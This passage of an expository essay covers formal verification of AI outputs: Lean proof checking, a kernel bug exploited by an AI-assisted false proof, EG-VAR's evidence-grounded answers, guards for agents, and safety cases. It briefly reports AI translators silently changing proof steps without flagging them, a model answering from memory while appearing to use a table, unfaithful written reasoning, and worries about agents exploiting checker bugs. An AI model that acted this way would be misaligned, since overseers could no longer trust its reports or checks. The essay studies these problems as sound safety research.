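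*Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) also defines a measure based on the average number of guesses an attacker needs. He would need 5,000.5 guesses on average before the check and about 4,999.5 after it, so the leak reduces the average by about one guess. All three results are correct. Min-entropy is the relevant measure if the attacker has one more try before the machine keeps the card, and the average number of guesses is if he can keep trying.

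Min-entropy isn't always the stricter measure. Suppose a door is locked 90% of the time, and an attacker reads a sensor that is right 80% of the time. Even when the sensor reads "open", the door is about 69% likely to be locked, so "locked" remains the attacker's best guess. The sensor doesn't improve the attacker's chance of guessing correctly, so the min-entropy leakage is 0, but the Shannon leakage is about 0.105 bits. *Generalised Entropies and Metric-Invariant Optimal Countermeasures for Information Leakage under Symmetric Constraints* (2018) gives a larger example with 30 possible secrets of unequal probability. Hiding the secret among 16 candidates can reduce the min-entropy leakage to zero, but reducing the Shannon leakage to zero requires all 30.

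The proof needs a description of the program and an assumption about the secret. If all secrets are equally likely and the program always gives the same output for the same secret, the min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. A program with two possible outputs therefore leaks 1 bit, whatever happens inside it. For other programs, it can be hard to determine whether the leakage stays within a chosen limit, a problem that *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) examines. The assumption about the secret may also be wrong. If one customer in ten chose 1234, an attacker who tried that PIN would succeed 10% of the time, and a proof that assumed equally likely PINs wouldn't protect customers from this attack.

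### When the amount itself can't be certified

The amount of information or knowledge can be calculated exactly for a cash machine, but for other data even a correct figure may be impossible to prove. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed this limit in the 1970s for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string.

The argument resembles the one that no program can compute this complexity for every string, but here the program searches through proofs. If a formal system proves only true statements and a program can list its proofs, then a program of perhaps 10,000 bits could search them for a proof that some particular string has a complexity above a million bits, and then print that string. This would contradict the proof, because a program far shorter than a million bits would have printed the string, so the system contains no such proof for any string.

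The same argument works for every limit larger than the length of the search program. So for each formal system there is a constant, and the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity above it, even though nearly all long strings do.

The theorem rules out only proofs that a string's complexity is above the constant. One can still prove that a string's complexity is at most 10,000 bits by presenting a program of that length and running it until it prints the string. A time limit, as in epiplexity, removes this particular obstacle to proving that a string has no short description, because one could in principle run every short program for the permitted number of steps.

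Mutual information has a different problem, because it depends on probabilities that researchers usually have to estimate from samples. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method that produces a lower bound (a figure the true value is very likely to exceed) without assumptions about the source. With N samples, the bound can't grow faster than the logarithm of N.

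For example, suppose each sample is a pair of code numbers, and in 1,000 samples the two numbers always match and no number occurs in more than one pair. If the numbers come from a list of a million equally likely codes, this happens about 61% of the time, and the mutual information is about 20 bits. If the list has 2¹⁰⁰ codes, the samples look the same, but the mutual information is 100 bits. A method that must be right in both cases can't give more than about 20 bits.

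*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the result with a smaller maximum, log N, or about 10 bits for 1,000 samples. Certifying 20 bits would take about a million samples, and 100 bits about 10³⁰. An estimate of 100 bits from a smaller sample may be accurate, but its accuracy depends on assumptions about the source that the samples can't confirm.

Certifying how often a system is wrong can therefore be much easier than certifying how much information it has. With 99 checked questions, Mohri and Hashimoto's method can guarantee that at least 90% of answers are free of errors on average, if new questions come from the same source. No method could certify more than about 7 bits of mutual information from 99 samples of an unknown source, even if the true figure were in the thousands.

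## Can a proof checker certify an AI system's reasoning?

The guarantee from Mohri and Hashimoto's filter holds on average across answers, whereas a proof checker tests each conclusion individually. The checker needs neither a sample of checked questions nor information about the system that reached the conclusion. If it accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

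### An untrusted author and a small checker

Lean is a programming language in which people and language models can write mathematical statements and proofs. D'Agostino and Floridi's harder example about the doors had three premises: A or B is locked, C is locked if A is, and C is locked if B is. In Lean, the theorem and its proof look like this:

```
theorem C_locked (A B C : Prop)
    (report : A ∨ B) (ruleA : A → C) (ruleB : B → C) : C :=
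  Or.elim report ruleA ruleB
```

The letters A, B and C stand for "door A is locked" and so on, and `Prop` is Lean's word for a statement. The second line gives each premise a label and then states the conclusion, C. The last line is the proof.

Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, explain that Lean treats a statement as a type, like "number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as an expression of that type. Checking a proof is then much like checking that a program never puts text where a number belongs. `Or.elim` is Lean's rule for reasoning by cases. It takes a proof of "P or Q", a way to get from P to R, and a way to get from Q to R, and it gives back a proof of R. Lean fits the premises to the rule:

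1. `report` is a proof of "A or B", so P is A and Q is B.
2. `ruleA` leads from A to C, so R is C.
3. `ruleB` has to lead from B to C, and it does.
4. The result is a proof of C, which is what the theorem states.

If the proof had used `ruleA` twice, Lean would have rejected it, because `ruleA` shows that A implies C and the proof also needed a step showing that B implies C.

People usually build longer proofs with tactics, commands that replace the current goal with simpler ones until none is left. A tactic can be a complicated program, but nobody has to trust it, because it only helps construct an expression like the one above, and a small component of Lean called the kernel checks that expression once it is finished.

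This makes it safe to let a language model write proofs. If it guesses wrong or cites a theorem that doesn't exist, it wastes only time, however often it fails. An author can still openly avoid proving something in Lean, either by writing the placeholder `sorry` where a proof is missing or by declaring a statement to be an axiom. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can check for any that shouldn't be there.

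### When the checker is wrong

The kernel is a program, and it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof contained no placeholders and Lean accepted it, but it was wrong.

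Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains the mistake in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). When the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it dropped one part of the definition before checking it. Someone who put a faulty expression there could make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. An earlier stage catches such expressions in ordinary Lean code, but a program could exploit the bug by sending definitions straight to the kernel. Three days after the disproof appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

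The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. Nanoda examined the part that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug let through an expression used in the proof. The bug had been fixed by then, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old and lacked the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

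De Moura concluded that a second checker still helps if people keep both checkers up to date, because the false proof needed two different bugs. Lawrence Paulson (2026), who has long worked on a rival proof assistant, is more skeptical. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares the extra checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that doesn't start when your own car breaks down. He prefers an older design by Robin Milner, in which only the rules of inference can create a theorem, so the program doesn't have to store the proof. This saves a lot of memory, but it leaves outsiders with no proof to recheck, which matters more when the author is an AI system.

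A better remedy is a checker with a proof of its own soundness. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, had Claude write such a checker, con-leche, under his close supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that, according to the proof, everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept one unless set theory is inconsistent.

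The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so the argument is somewhat circular, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two are unlikely to share a compiler bug. Some things must still be trusted, but they are now rather few. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

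### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the reason was a sign error that invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction that the other two depended on.

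The mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. Lean is good at catching sign errors, because they usually make the next step of the proof fail. Still, three withdrawals among some 400 manuscripts without code don't establish much about the error rate in either group.

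Even when a manuscript comes with Lean code, Lean may not have checked its main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and says that for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI claimed only that the code went with the papers.

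Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before anyone relies on such code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

When Buzzard wrote in November, people hadn't yet systematically asked all of these questions about OpenAI's manuscripts, though he had no reason to expect bad answers.

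Answering the second question can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked him to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In principle anyone can recheck a Lean proof, but rechecking the longest ones currently requires a very large computer. De Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that the current way of running external checkers won't work at that size.

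### The Riemann hypothesis

Eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero and has consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. It has no accompanying paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, Torres reports.

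The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof is correct. They went through Buzzard's four questions:

| Question | What they did |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file |
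| Does it prove that statement? | They put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the exported file |

The exported file is inert data, so any malicious code in the original couldn't have interfered with these last checks.

It took about a day to certify a proof that nobody had read. This was possible because people had already written the statement for other purposes, and it is short enough for experts to check by eye. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Mathematicians would much rather have a proof they can follow, and the checked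 proof doesn't show why the hypothesis is true, but it is a far stronger reason to believe the hypothesis than the readable draft.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't answer Buzzard's first question. He illustrates the danger with a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, although Lean accepts it as well-formed.

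Someone would notice this mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement. An error that makes the statement easier to prove is worse. Suppose the translator required a, b and c to be positive but wrote "n is a multiple of 4" instead of "n is at least 3". Fermat himself could prove that, and Lean would correctly accept the proof, although it would leave out the cases that made the theorem famous.

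Sometimes the statement alone is very long. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom recently had its AI system prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which an AI system wrote. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. He thinks by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

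Proving a theorem can expose some errors in its statement but not others. If the definitions had left a group off the list, the theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and the proof would have failed. But if a definition is too broad and the list includes groups that don't belong, the theorem is still true and the proof succeeds.

### How well do models translate?

*FaithSieve* listed the ways automatic translation goes wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) measures how often this happens, using 227 university-level mathematical statements and eight AI systems. A translation counts as faithful if Lean accepts it as well-formed and two language models from different families both judge that it means the same as the original. This test agreed with the majority of human judges on 91.5% of a random sample. It rarely passed an unfaithful translation but rejected some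 faithful ones.

The researchers' own tool-using system produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed as faithful. People reviewed all the rejections behind this gap of 29.5 percentage points and confirmed real errors in 23.8% of all the statements. Lean had accepted these even though they meant the wrong thing, so checking only whether the code compiled would have missed them all.

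Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, accepted 83% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 83% of Claude Opus 5.5's, compared with 21% of its own first attempts. Most of the translations it still rejected were probably right, since a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only 4 of the 54 rejected translations that had compiled.

Claude Opus 5.5 was therefore reviewing some of its own translations, which is not ideal, although the researchers had compared such reviews with human judgments of the older system's output. If the figure is about right, current models seldom mistranslate a self-contained statement from a university course. The test doesn't cover statements like Axiom's, where the difficulty is in the thousands of lines of definitions.

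Translating a whole proof is harder than translating a statement. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people often confuse. One is to produce any Lean proof of a correctly translated theorem, using a written proof as a guide. The other is to translate the written proof itself, so that each step in Lean means the same as the corresponding sentence. An AI system attempting the second task can end up doing the first, by replacing a written step that doesn't work with one that does, without flagging the change. Lean then accepts the proof even though the written version still contains the mistake.

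They report this kind of mismatch between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof is meant to show that solutions can "blow up", or grow without limit in a finite time. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No program can do that. The result rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but it doesn't indicate how often a good translator goes wrong on actual papers.

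How much the mismatch matters depends on how the proof is used. If the Lean statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem is true even if the paper contains errors. But a mathematician who borrows a step from the paper for another purpose is relying on an argument that Lean never checked.

### From proofs to facts

Mathematicians can prove a theorem from axioms alone, but most questions people ask a language model are about the world, and Lean can't look up facts. In the door example, Lean takes the premise `report` as given. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) presents EG-VAR, a system built on Lean that requires a record of where such a premise came from. So far it works with single tables of data.

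Suppose a table lists the doors of a building with the number of times each was opened last week, and someone asks which door people used most. EG-VAR would go about it as follows:

1. A language model translates the question into a formal goal that has a gap for the answer.
2. The model calls tools, which are fixed programs that look up cells, filter rows or add up columns. The software that runs them records each result, for example that row 12 has the largest number in the "openings" column and that the "door" column in row 12 reads "A".
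3. A rule written for this table links such entries to claims about the world. Here it would say that the name in the "door" column identifies the door that the row is about.
4. The model proposes an answer and a proof that it follows from the recorded results and the rules, and Lean checks the proof.

If Lean accepts the proof, the system labels the answer VERIFIED. If not, the model receives the error message and can try again. The system abstains if Lean has not accepted a proof after a fixed number of steps.

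The model can't make up evidence, because the only rule that yields the label VERIFIED requires a record that the model can't create, from the software that runs the tools. Ren proves that every verified answer traces back to at least one recorded tool result, and that everything else in the proof comes from Lean's standard axioms, EG-VAR's own definitions or the rules for the table. Anyone with the proof file can recheck it in Lean without the language model. The definitions take up about 1,000 lines of Lean, not counting the table rules. One table of countries' populations has 63 rules.

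EG-VAR also has weaker labels (supported, plausible and speculative) for claims with less justification. A conclusion can never have a stronger label than its weakest premise, so a conclusion that depends on a guess can't be presented as a verified fact.

### Three tests of EG-VAR

Ren first compared EG-VAR with three simpler ways of using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 120 questions about tables:

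| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model sees the table but has no tools | 107 (89.2%) |
| It can use all the tools | 113 (94.2%) |
| It can use the tools chosen for that table | 114 (95.0%) |
| EG-VAR | 120 (100%) |

EG-VAR got its perfect score on questions selected because they were unambiguous. It also received a formal version of each question, which Ren had prepared beforehand with the help of language models, while the other methods received only the English. Part of its six-question lead may therefore come from having the question stated exactly rather than from Lean's check of the answer.

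In the second test, Ren altered the tables to contradict what the model had learned in training, then had it compare two entries. Some changes were absurd, such as a GDP of 50 dollars for Italy. Others were plausible, such as a height of 4,500 metres for Mont Blanc, which put it below Monte Rosa at 4,634. With tools, Sonnet followed the table in 16 of 20 cases with absurd changes and 18 of 20 with plausible ones. Without tools, it did so in 16 and 10 cases respectively. In every other case it gave the answer that was correct in the real world. EG-VAR followed the table every time.

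Haiku 4.5, a weaker model from the same family, also followed the table every time once it had tools. Ren found that the more capable model was the one that relied on memory instead. This may not hold more generally, since the tests covered only two models with 20 questions in each test, but it suggests that a more capable model doesn't necessarily follow its sources more closely.

The third test is the most realistic, because the language model also had to translate the questions:

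| Outcome | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| Question was ambiguous | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Reference answer was wrong | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Translation error | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| System abstained | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Model gave up | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Sonnet made translation errors on four of 120 questions and Opus on two, too few to show that either translates better. Sonnet's 84.2% is well below the 95% it reached with the same tools and no proofs. Some of this difference comes from how the results are counted, since ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers have their own rows here. But eight of Sonnet's 120 questions ended with no answer. A user of the system gets fewer answers but can inspect the grounds for each one.

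### What "verified" leaves out

Ren's threat model excludes three kinds of error. First, the formal goal may not express the question, as in the translation errors above. Second, a rule for the table may be wrong. For example, if a building has a door A on each of two floors, the rule that each name identifies one door is false, and Lean will derive false conclusions from it. Third, the data in the table may be false.

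The test with altered tables illustrates this last exclusion. EG-VAR certifies what follows from the table, so its perfect score there included certifying false claims about mountains and economies. Ren intended this, since a source that disagrees with the model is often right. But when Sonnet ignored the table in this test, it gave the true answer, and EG-VAR labeled the false one VERIFIED. "Verified from this table" would be a more accurate label.

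The system's reliability therefore depends on the quality of the rules and the table. Ren argues that this is manageable because a curator has to audit the rules for a table only once and can then reuse them for every question about it. In these tests, however, language models wrote the rules and criticized each other's work, while people supervised the process without reading every rule. The system improves matters by leaving fewer places where errors can occur and recording them together, but someone still has to read the rules to find those errors.

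### Does written reasoning show how a model got its answer?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can help a model find an answer without describing how the model found it. Calderon and colleagues found that models recalled many facts only after they had been allowed to think. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59, they found that its network had not used the method Claude described.

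Ren's altered tables point to a related problem. In one of its errors with tools, Sonnet compared the GDP of Madrid and Berlin and gave the answer that fits the real world, even though it had access to the table's figures. Someone who saw only that the model had the table and what it answered would naturally assume that the answer came from the table.

This evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists of one arithmetic problem and a handful of comparisons, all on models that newer ones have replaced, so it can't show how often the written reasoning of current models is misleading.

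A checked proof doesn't depend on the answer to this question. The proof that C is locked is valid whether the model worked it out, copied it from a textbook or found it by chance, and even if the model's intentions were bad, because the proof justifies the conclusion and doesn't describe what went on in the network. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that as AI systems wrote longer proofs, some people worried that the systems might find it easier to exploit a bug in the kernel than to prove what was asked. He hasn't seen an AI agent try this without being told to. If one did, the remedy would be a better checker, and people could build it without finding out what the agent had been thinking.

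For the same reason, a checked proof is poor evidence about the model that wrote it. A model may produce one valid proof after a thousand bad attempts, and Lean accepts that proof just as it would have if it had been the first attempt. Deciding whether to believe the model's next answer, if it comes without a proof, requires testing the model or, what is much harder, proving something about the network itself.

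## What else must be established before a checked claim can be relied on?

A valid proof stays valid, but the facts it starts from can change. Suppose that at noon Lean accepts a proof that door C is locked, and five minutes later somebody unlocks the door. A guard who still relies on the proof is now wrong about the door. EG-VAR records where the premises of a proof came from. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) defines when a system may still act on such a record.

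The paper's main example is an AI agent that helps a user, Oma, renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record stays in the agent's context, the text it receives with each request. It is still true, because the old draft did pass, but it gives the agent no reason to submit the new one. The paper's title comes from René Magritte's painting of a pipe, captioned "This is not a pipe." Similarly, a message that a draft is ready is neither the draft's readiness nor permission to submit it.

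### Three stores and four statuses

Alglave and Cousot divide the information that matters into three stores:

- Accepted domain knowledge is the standard for judging claims, such as the current passport rules. The running system need not have access to it.
- Source-derived knowledge is what the system has extracted from web pages, files and tool results, along with whatever follows from it. It can be wrong or out of date.
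- The context contains the messages selected for one request, and whatever the system's own rules derive from them.

Each store consists of facts and rules. One rule in the passport example is that a draft is ready if its picture is acceptable, the form is complete and Oma has confirmed it. A store may support a claim, its denial, both or neither, so every claim has one of four statuses. For "B is locked", a store of sensor readings could give any of these:

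| Status | What the store contains |
|---|---|
| Supported | A reading that B is locked |
| Refuted | A reading that B is open |
| Both | One reading of each kind |
| Neither | No reading from B |

The logicians Nuel Belnap and J. Michael Dunn developed this fourfold scheme in the 1970s. It suits a store that collects reports from many sources, because two conflicting readings from B don't affect the status of "A is locked" unless some rule connects them. In classical logic, the conflicting readings would entail every statement about every door. The scheme also distinguishes a missing reading from a reading that B is open.

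A message's claim is reliable only if all three stores support it without also supporting its denial. The source must also support that particular claim. Suppose the passport app reduces every scan to a small thumbnail, and a sharp scan and a blurred one produce the same thumbnail. The thumbnail shows that the app received a scan, but it doesn't support "the digits are readable", because a blurred scan could have produced it.

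Alglave and Cousot test the definition by giving the context a deliberately faulty rule, under which checks on the first draft imply that the second is ready. The context then supports the claim, but the other two stores support neither the claim nor its denial, so the claim is not reliable. They also describe a toy neural network that can produce two different messages from the same context, one about each draft. The system accepts the message about the first draft and rejects the other. It can therefore check each output separately without having to assess the network as a whole.

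### Evidence, authority and effect

Even a reliable claim doesn't entitle a system to act. Alglave and Cousot add three tests for each proposed action:

- Evidence: the system's history must contain a record for every claim that needs one, and no later event may have invalidated that record.
- Authority: the history must contain the permissions that the action requires.
- Effect: the action must change the world as recorded, and the specification must allow that change.

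The first two tests use the full history of events, because the context may leave events out or summarize them. When the agent asks to mark each of Oma's drafts as ready, it gets these results:

| Test | First draft | Second draft, after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim reliable? | Yes | No, only the context supports it |
| Is the evidence current? | Yes | No, the edit invalidated the form check |
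| Is there authority? | Yes | No, Oma has not confirmed this draft |
| Is the effect allowed? | Yes | Yes |

In this example, the picture in the second draft is acceptable, and the domain knowledge includes this fact. The system still has to check the picture again, because its history contains no check of that picture for the new draft. The definition therefore treats a true claim without evidence much as Gettier and Dretske treated a lucky belief, and the system may not act on the claim even though doing so would be harmless.

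### What a system can safely forget

An agent that works for a long time has to save space, and it can do so by storing several claims as a single item. Merging claims can change what follows from them. Alglave and Cousot prove that there is always a single best way to merge claims, given a finite set of claims and rules, a list of permitted merges, and a list of claims whose status must stay exact. It includes every permitted merge that leaves those statuses unchanged, whatever facts are added.

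Suppose there are two rules about the doors: if A is locked, C is locked, and if B is locked, C is locked. If the system needs an exact status only for "C is locked", it can store "A is locked" and "B is locked" as one item, because either one implies that C is locked.

If the rule about A is removed and the system then learns that A is locked, it stores the same merged item as before, and the remaining rule about B turns this into "C is locked". The status of that claim should be "neither", but the merge changes it to "supported" because the merged item doesn't record whether A or B is locked. This error occurs even though no sensor failed and no rule is wrong.

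If every rule has at most one premise, a program can find the best merge quickly. It works out what follows from each claim alone and from its denial alone, then merges claims that give the same results. This doesn't work for rules with two premises. Suppose the only rule is that C is locked if A is locked and the power is on. Alone, neither "A is locked" nor "B is locked" implies anything about C, so the two claims look interchangeable. But once the system learns that the power is on, "A is locked" implies that C is locked, and "B is locked" still doesn't.

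The program may therefore have to consider each claim together with every combination of other facts. Each additional claim doubles the number of combinations, so 30 claims give about a billion. Alglave and Cousot prove that deciding whether even one merge is safe is coNP-complete. One bad combination shows that a merge is unsafe and is easy to check, but unless P = NP, no method can quickly confirm in every case that none exists. The problem remains coNP-complete even if no chain of rules leads back to its start and only one claim and its denial need an exact status.

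As with neural network verification, a problem that is hard in the worst case may be manageable for a small application. A more serious limit is that the theorem covers only lists of claims with explicit rules. When a language model summarizes its earlier conversation, there is no such list, so someone has to check separately what the summary means and whether the sources support it.

### What a guard has to see

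Alglave and Cousot use "guard" for a program that allows or blocks an agent's actions, but their main theorem about guards also applies to human guards. A guard can allow exactly the acceptable actions only if situations it can't distinguish always call for the same decision. Otherwise, the most permissive safe guard allows an action only when it would be acceptable in every situation consistent with what the guard observes. In terms of the knowledge operator K, the guard allows an action only when it knows that the action is acceptable.

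Suppose the rule is "enter only if B is open", and the guard sees only whether A is locked. If A is locked, the possible worlds are LLL, LLO, LOL and LOO. B is open only in the last two, but the guard has to make the same decision in all four. Letting people in would break the rule in the first two worlds, and keeping them out would block permitted entry in the last two. The same problem arises when A is open. A guard that must never break the rule therefore can never let anyone in, which makes the entrance useless.

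This guard needs a sensor on B or a dependable connection between the doors. More computing power would not help. Suppose an interlock keeps exactly one of A and B open. Only the worlds LOL, LOO, OLL and OLO remain possible, so the guard can let people in whenever A is locked and always be right. If the interlock can jam, the designers have to add the other four worlds, and the guard goes back to refusing everyone. Alglave and Cousot prove that adding possible worlds can never make the best safe guard allow more. But if the designers leave out a world that can occur, the guard may let someone in when B is locked.

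A guard's reasons have the same limit as its decisions. The guard that sees only A can refuse entry, but it can't truthfully give "B is locked" as the reason, because B may be open. A guard can safely report a reason only if that reason holds in every world that fits what the guard sees.

The passport agent faces this problem if Oma edits her draft just before the agent marks it as ready and nothing records the edit. The history is then the same as if she had not touched the draft, so no analysis of the history can reveal the edit. The guard needs a service that observes edits. Similarly, a filter that checks only an agent's outgoing requests can't enforce a rule that depends on the current state of a document.

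Checking whether a given set of sensors is enough is easy if there is a complete table of situations and readings. For every pair of situations that call for opposite decisions, at least one sensor must give different readings. Finding the smallest such set is much harder. Alglave and Cousot prove that deciding whether some set of at most k sensors is enough is NP-complete, so no method finds such a set quickly in every case unless P = NP.

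### What the machine checks cover

Alglave and Cousot encoded their theorems in Lean. The Lean proofs include the result that a best merge exists, but the fast method for rules with one premise and the result that merging is hard in general have only written proofs. They also used Z3, an automatic solver, to confirm 110 judgments about a formal description of the passport example, such as whether a claim is reliable or why the system rejects an action.

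They also deleted the one line that makes Oma's edit invalidate the earlier form check. Of the 110 judgments, only the three that depended on this line then failed. The protection against outdated evidence works only if somebody has specified which events make which evidence outdated. No machine has checked that the description given to Z3 matches the one in the paper.

A software library runs the same tests before an agent acts. In one trial, it exported a PDF of a draft the user had confirmed and blocked the export of a draft edited after confirmation. In another, it allowed all three valid actions and blocked all five invalid ones. Checking only permissions and whether the action matched its record would have let four of the invalid ones through. Both trials were very small, used invented cases and involved no language model. Removing any one of the library's five main acceptance tests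 didn't change the results, so they don't show that each test is needed.

The application has to supply the domain knowledge, the meaning of each message, the list of which sources support which claims, and the policy on who may do what. The theorems take all of these as given. If the designers know the domain only partly, they can supply two versions of the domain knowledge, one with only what is certainly justified and one with everything that might be. The system then accepts a claim only if the first version supports it and the second doesn't support its denial. This avoids false precision, but somebody still has to justify both versions.

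### Guaranteed safe AI

The set of possible worlds that a guard needs is a small model of its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, makes such a model part of a general approach to AI safety. Its three components are:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's surroundings behave and what effects its actions could have;
- a safety specification, which states a property that the system must satisfy;
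- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

For a robot that opens and closes doors, the world model could describe how each door responds to the robot, and the specification could be that doors A and B are never open at the same time. The verifier would then try to prove that the robot's control program never leads to a state where both are open. The definition also allows guarantees weaker than a full proof, such as ones that hold only in the limit.

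One objection is that nobody can prove the world model is right. If someone props door B open with a wedge and the model doesn't include wedges, the proof is still valid even though both doors are open.

Testing a world model's predictions helps, but *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish the model's safety. Errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions, and they may persist when the model is updated. For example, a robot might predict perfectly how the doors will respond to it but start from an old record of which ones are open. Relying on that record is the same mistake as relying on the check of Oma's first draft.

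According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model needs only the detail that matters for the specification and the place where the system will work, so the robot's model can leave out the colour of the doors. They also recommend that the model overestimate what could happen, where feasible. If the model allows anyone to open any door at any time, the proof covers the wedge even though nobody anticipated it.

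This second reply is better, because a model can be wrong in its details and still include everything that actually happens. But allowing for more possibilities can make a guarantee unattainable, as Alglave and Cousot's theorem about adding worlds shows. If anyone can open any door at any time, no robot can guarantee that A and B are never both open. The designers would have to settle for a weaker specification, such as "the robot never opens B while A is open", or justify excluding some of the possibilities.

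The definition also allows a probability distribution over several world models. Suppose the designers give 99% to a model in which the interlock never fails, and 1% to one in which there is a 10% chance each year that both doors will be open. The overall chance is then 0.1% a year. The guarantee now accounts for some doubt about the model, but the 99% is still the designers' judgment, and the calculation leaves out any failure that appears in none of the models.

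These replies seem adequate for a robot in a building with a few doors and locked wiring cabinets, but they are much less convincing for a system that talks to millions of people, where even writing the specification is difficult.

Recent work tries to make the model easier to check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should learn a predictive model from experience while building a simpler symbolic version for a verifier to analyse. It cites research in which the error introduced by simplifying a learned model could be measured. An agent that tracked this error could notice when its model stopped matching the world, instead of assuming that the two always match. However, the paper sets out a research programme, and its evidence that the parts can work together comes from separate results. Yu's survey, published eight months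 later, still lists measurements that are needed to connect a model's behaviour in tests to safety in operation.

### Safety cases

Developers have begun to work on a less exact kind of argument, the safety case, for their most capable models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to assess whether companies comply with future regulation.

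OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes measures that such a case could cite, including sandboxes that contain models during research and close monitoring once staff use the models.

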